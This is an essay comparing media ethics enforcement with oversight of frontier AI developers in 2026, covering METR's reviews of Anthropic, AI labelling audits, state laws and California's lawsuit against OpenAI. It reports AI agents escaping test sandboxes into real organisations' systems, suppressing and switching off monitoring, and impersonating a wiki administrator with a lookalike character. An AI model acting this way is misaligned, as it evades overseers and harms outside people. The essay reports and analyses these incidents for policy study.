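Labelling AI-generated content usually depends on two companies. The AI tool's maker attaches a machine-readable mark to the file, and the platform has to read the mark and show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who has led work on the main industry standard, told Indicator that many platforms read these marks but sometimes use them only internally.

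Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

These percentages depend heavily on which tools the auditor used. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some of Meta's images that Instagram recognised. A test with more OpenAI images would have made most of these platforms look better.

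In 2025 the research group AI Forensics looked at other people's posts and found labels on about half of the content with AI imagery in TikTok's search results. On Instagram it found labels on 23% of such posts, although that was only 13 posts. None of these figures measures how well labels would work against someone determined to deceive, who could choose an AI tool that leaves no mark.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI labels, said the March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is fair to Instagram but too harsh on the others, since four of the five platforms had improved in about five months. But they may have been preparing for the laws that were about to take effect.

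Both of Indicator's audits took place before the EU's labelling duties began to apply in August 2026, so they provide a baseline, which studies of ethics codes usually lack. Repeating them would be an imperfect test of the duties' effect, because the European code is written for companies that provide or use generative AI, and not every social media platform does. Google and Meta make AI tools and run platforms, so their results would be the most informative.

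## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Unlike the companies' earlier promises, the EU's labelling duties let someone outside the company punish a breach. This is one of four conditions that seem to have helped rules take hold in the media. The others are a limit that people can state plainly, a record to check conduct against, and a public able to notice a breach. The Associated Press's ban on altering the content of photographs met all four fairly well. Photographers knew they could not erase a video camera from a picture, editors could ask for the original file, the agency could drop an offender, and rivals or bloggers sometimes noticed the alterations.

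People who use AI to make pictures and text are in much the same position as those photographers. A ban on passing off a generated picture as a photograph is just as clear, and a newspaper can fire someone for breaking it. The evidence is weaker because a generated picture has no original file to check, but most of what journalism learned should still apply. Those lessons are harder to apply to the companies that develop AI.

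### Some lines are plain and others are not

Rules on containing a model during a test can be very plain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. A rule that such tests must have no route to the internet leaves little room for dispute, and an engineer can check the connection before the test starts.

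Clear limits are much harder to set for a model's general tendencies. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, and that if they did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It is hard to see what evidence would prove that second estimate wrong, whereas an editor can establish that a boat is missing from a picture.

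Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. They do publish scores on alignment tests, but a model may score well because it learned to do well on those tests during training.

Setting a numerical limit doesn't always help. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above. The limit was clear, but nobody could measure the speed-up well enough to know whether the company had passed it. Toning photographs raises a different problem, because everybody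 can see the picture but nobody can say where the limit lies.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and was the evaluator that read the private report. Its reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing in AI to World Press Photo's file comparison.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR expected the company to revise the public text, so the review had some effect even without a penalty.

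In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different risk on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

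METR had far more access for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, did about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

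METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

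World Press Photo disqualifies photographers from its contest if they won't send a file it asks for. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests without any such penalty, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could tell the public about this but could not require Anthropic to go through with the check.

METR also needs the companies' goodwill. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it lists five large AI companies that have given it access and free use of their models, and it admitted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

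A committee of British MPs is now testing how far the secrecy extends. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company can keep commercial secrets from the public and still show them to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. That seems a reasonable answer to the commercial objection, because MPs do not build AI models, although a committee can leak.

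AI companies at least keep enormous records, and no newspaper has had such a complete record of its photographers' work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three of the four incidents. It came across the fourth while assembling files for METR, an outside checker, so the outside check helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

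But the first search missed an incident, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the wider search had flagged. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Photo editors had to consider whether a dishonest photographer had tampered with an original file, but they never had to worry about tampering by the equipment itself.

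### Who can punish a developer

State law now supplies some of the power that METR lacks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both states can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest first fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. By comparison, Central's fine for *The Connection* was about 0.7% of its advertising revenue.

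A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. The audits may matter more than the fines, because developers will no longer be able to choose whether to be audited. But outside certification did not visibly reduce chemical companies' emissions, so the audits' effect will depend largely on what the auditors have to check.

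SB 53 also lets California fine a company for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, much as legal risk made some media lawyers wary of detailed ethics codes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding commitments on its internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility. He added that it had backed SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version.

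California has also turned to older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had been open about what went wrong. As of early December, no ruling had been reported.

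Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted each person misled as a violation.

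Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants an order to stop them. An order could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, which a small fine would not do.

Part of the case is that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If that argument succeeds, companies that break voluntary commitments will risk legal liability as well as embarrassment.

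Congress could still take some of these powers from the states. In November 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 35 other attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Mowshowitz reports that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would also have overridden significant parts of state law. A single federal rule might be better than several state ones, but only if somebody enforces it.

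### Who would notice

Readers could see that TIME had darkened its cover photograph because an unaltered copy sat beside it on newsstands. Users of ChatGPT could likewise see that it had started to flatter them. But the public can't see what happens inside a company before it releases a model, and the most serious incidents of 2026 began there.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, though some of the others may have been minor. But in another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. In May the agents had begun making edits under the name of one of the wiki's administrators, in one case by replacing a Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic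 letter.

Employees may be the best substitute for an observant public. Crew members helped British newspapers expose faked documentaries, and SB 53's whistleblower protections could encourage AI researchers to speak up too. But researchers may have to explain a training method that the company regards as its most valuable secret, which is harder than describing a staged scene in a sentence, as a crew member could.

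### Where the comparison breaks down

Photojournalism has thousands of freelancers, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. In one way this makes rules easier to enforce, since an inspector has few places to visit and knows who is responsible. It also makes the most severe penalty harder to use. Reuters could drop Adnan Hajj and withdraw all his pictures without much trouble to its customers, but a government would hesitate to shut down a company whose models run in hospitals, banks and government offices.

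AI companies also face stronger competitive pressure. A newspaper loses little by rejecting a doctored photograph, while an AI company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, says that AI companies' leaders excuse themselves by arguing that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He thinks this gives them a duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances. Competition also explains the redactions, since rivals could use the missing details to build better models. Photographers have no comparable reason to hide their original files.

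Another difference is that a person chose every deception in the media cases, as when Brian Walski decided to join two frames. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody chose individually. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

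Dismissal can't deter a model, so the rule has to apply to the people who set up the test. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, but has since stopped doing so. The change is an ordinary workplace rule, and in that sense the media's experience is still useful. But it covers only the mistakes that staff can foresee, while a rule against faking photographs covers any method a photographer might think of.

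Finally, corrections can't undo some of the harm AI could cause. TIME could replace its cover and World Press Photo could take back a prize, but nobody can recall a stolen model once copies are circulating. This is a difference of degree, because science reporting has also done permanent damage. The *Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper in 2010, after children had already died of measles. But the worst harms that researchers fear from AI are much larger, and a profession that learns mainly from its scandals would have to survive them before it could learn from them.

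### Act early, wait, or prepare

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma, and the debate about AI includes three main responses to it.

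Some people want strict rules before anything terrible happens. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. The institute expects human extinction if researchers use anything like today's methods to build AI far more capable than people, and it calls for an aggressive policy response before that happens. If it is right, rules for this risk can't be written after the disaster, because nobody would survive to write them.

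*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* makes a milder version of this argument, calling for an independent regulator with the power to inspect companies. It argues that the United States did not wait for a reactor to melt down before creating one for nuclear power. But the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, nine years after fuel partly melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Until then, one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

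Acting before a disaster is difficult because nobody knows how likely it is. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, notes that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Estimates vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

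Supporters of early action can answer that 2% is still alarming for something irreversible. This is a good argument for inspections and secure testing, which cost relatively little, but a weaker one for halting development, which would also delay any good the technology might do.

Others would wait for better evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should focus on reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, because drastic restrictions based on speculation could themselves do harm. Early rules do sometimes prove inadequate. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, for example, hardly mentioned general-purpose models, and legislators had to write rules for them after ChatGPT appeared.

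If we wait for evidence, it may arrive too late. Waiting also helps only if somebody collects the evidence and lets others see it. Most of METR's best evidence is redacted, so the public could know little more after another year of waiting. People who favour waiting can consistently support compulsory reporting and audits, and many do. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, rather than simply waiting.

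The third response is to prepare rules and institutions now, so that a smaller incident can bring them into force. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, argued for preparation in a lecture in Toronto, telling the audience that whether they put the risk at 5%, 50% or 90%, it was "something we need to be prepared for" (Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). Holden Karnofsky made the idea more specific in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The companies' frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do, follow the same approach.

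Preparation only helps if something triggers the response, and a small incident may never happen, or a company may keep it quiet. Karnofsky's approach partly avoids this problem because a dangerous test result can be the trigger, so nobody has to get hurt first. But somebody still has to interpret the result honestly and promptly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, and the company did not say it had met one until November. An outside evaluator with a legal right to the data would make the trigger more reliable.

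### Do warning shots change policy?

People who study AI risk call an incident a warning shot if it does limited harm but shows that something much worse could happen. The case for preparing depends heavily on whether governments and companies respond to such incidents.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a crisis opens a brief "window" for policy change, and that those who already have a proposal are best placed to use it. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that their influence on policy varied a lot, depending partly on whether an organised group was ready to press for change. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the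 following year.

In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that AI companies would respond so readily. He suggested that even a dramatic incident might not persuade them to slow down or withdraw their models, because people who wanted to continue could explain it away.

The incidents of 2026 partly support his view. Anthropic said in a letter to Congress that some of its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", though Mowshowitz says it later walked this back. But OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training, which is more than he seems to have expected. Cotra links the incidents and the fast pace of progress to a growing belief among researchers and industry leaders that development should slow down soon.

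Governments have mostly asked questions. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a House of Commons letter (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs a different parliamentary committee from Byrne's, asked Britain's minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Later that month the minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he announced no new rule.

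None of the three state laws was a response to the break-in. SB 53 was already in force, New York had passed its law, and Illinois signed SB 315 in July, too soon for legislators to have drafted it in reply. But four or five months is a short time to judge legislatures, since even the Oil Pollution Act took well over a year. The clearest government action so far is Bonta's lawsuit, which he could bring quickly because it relies on laws that already existed.
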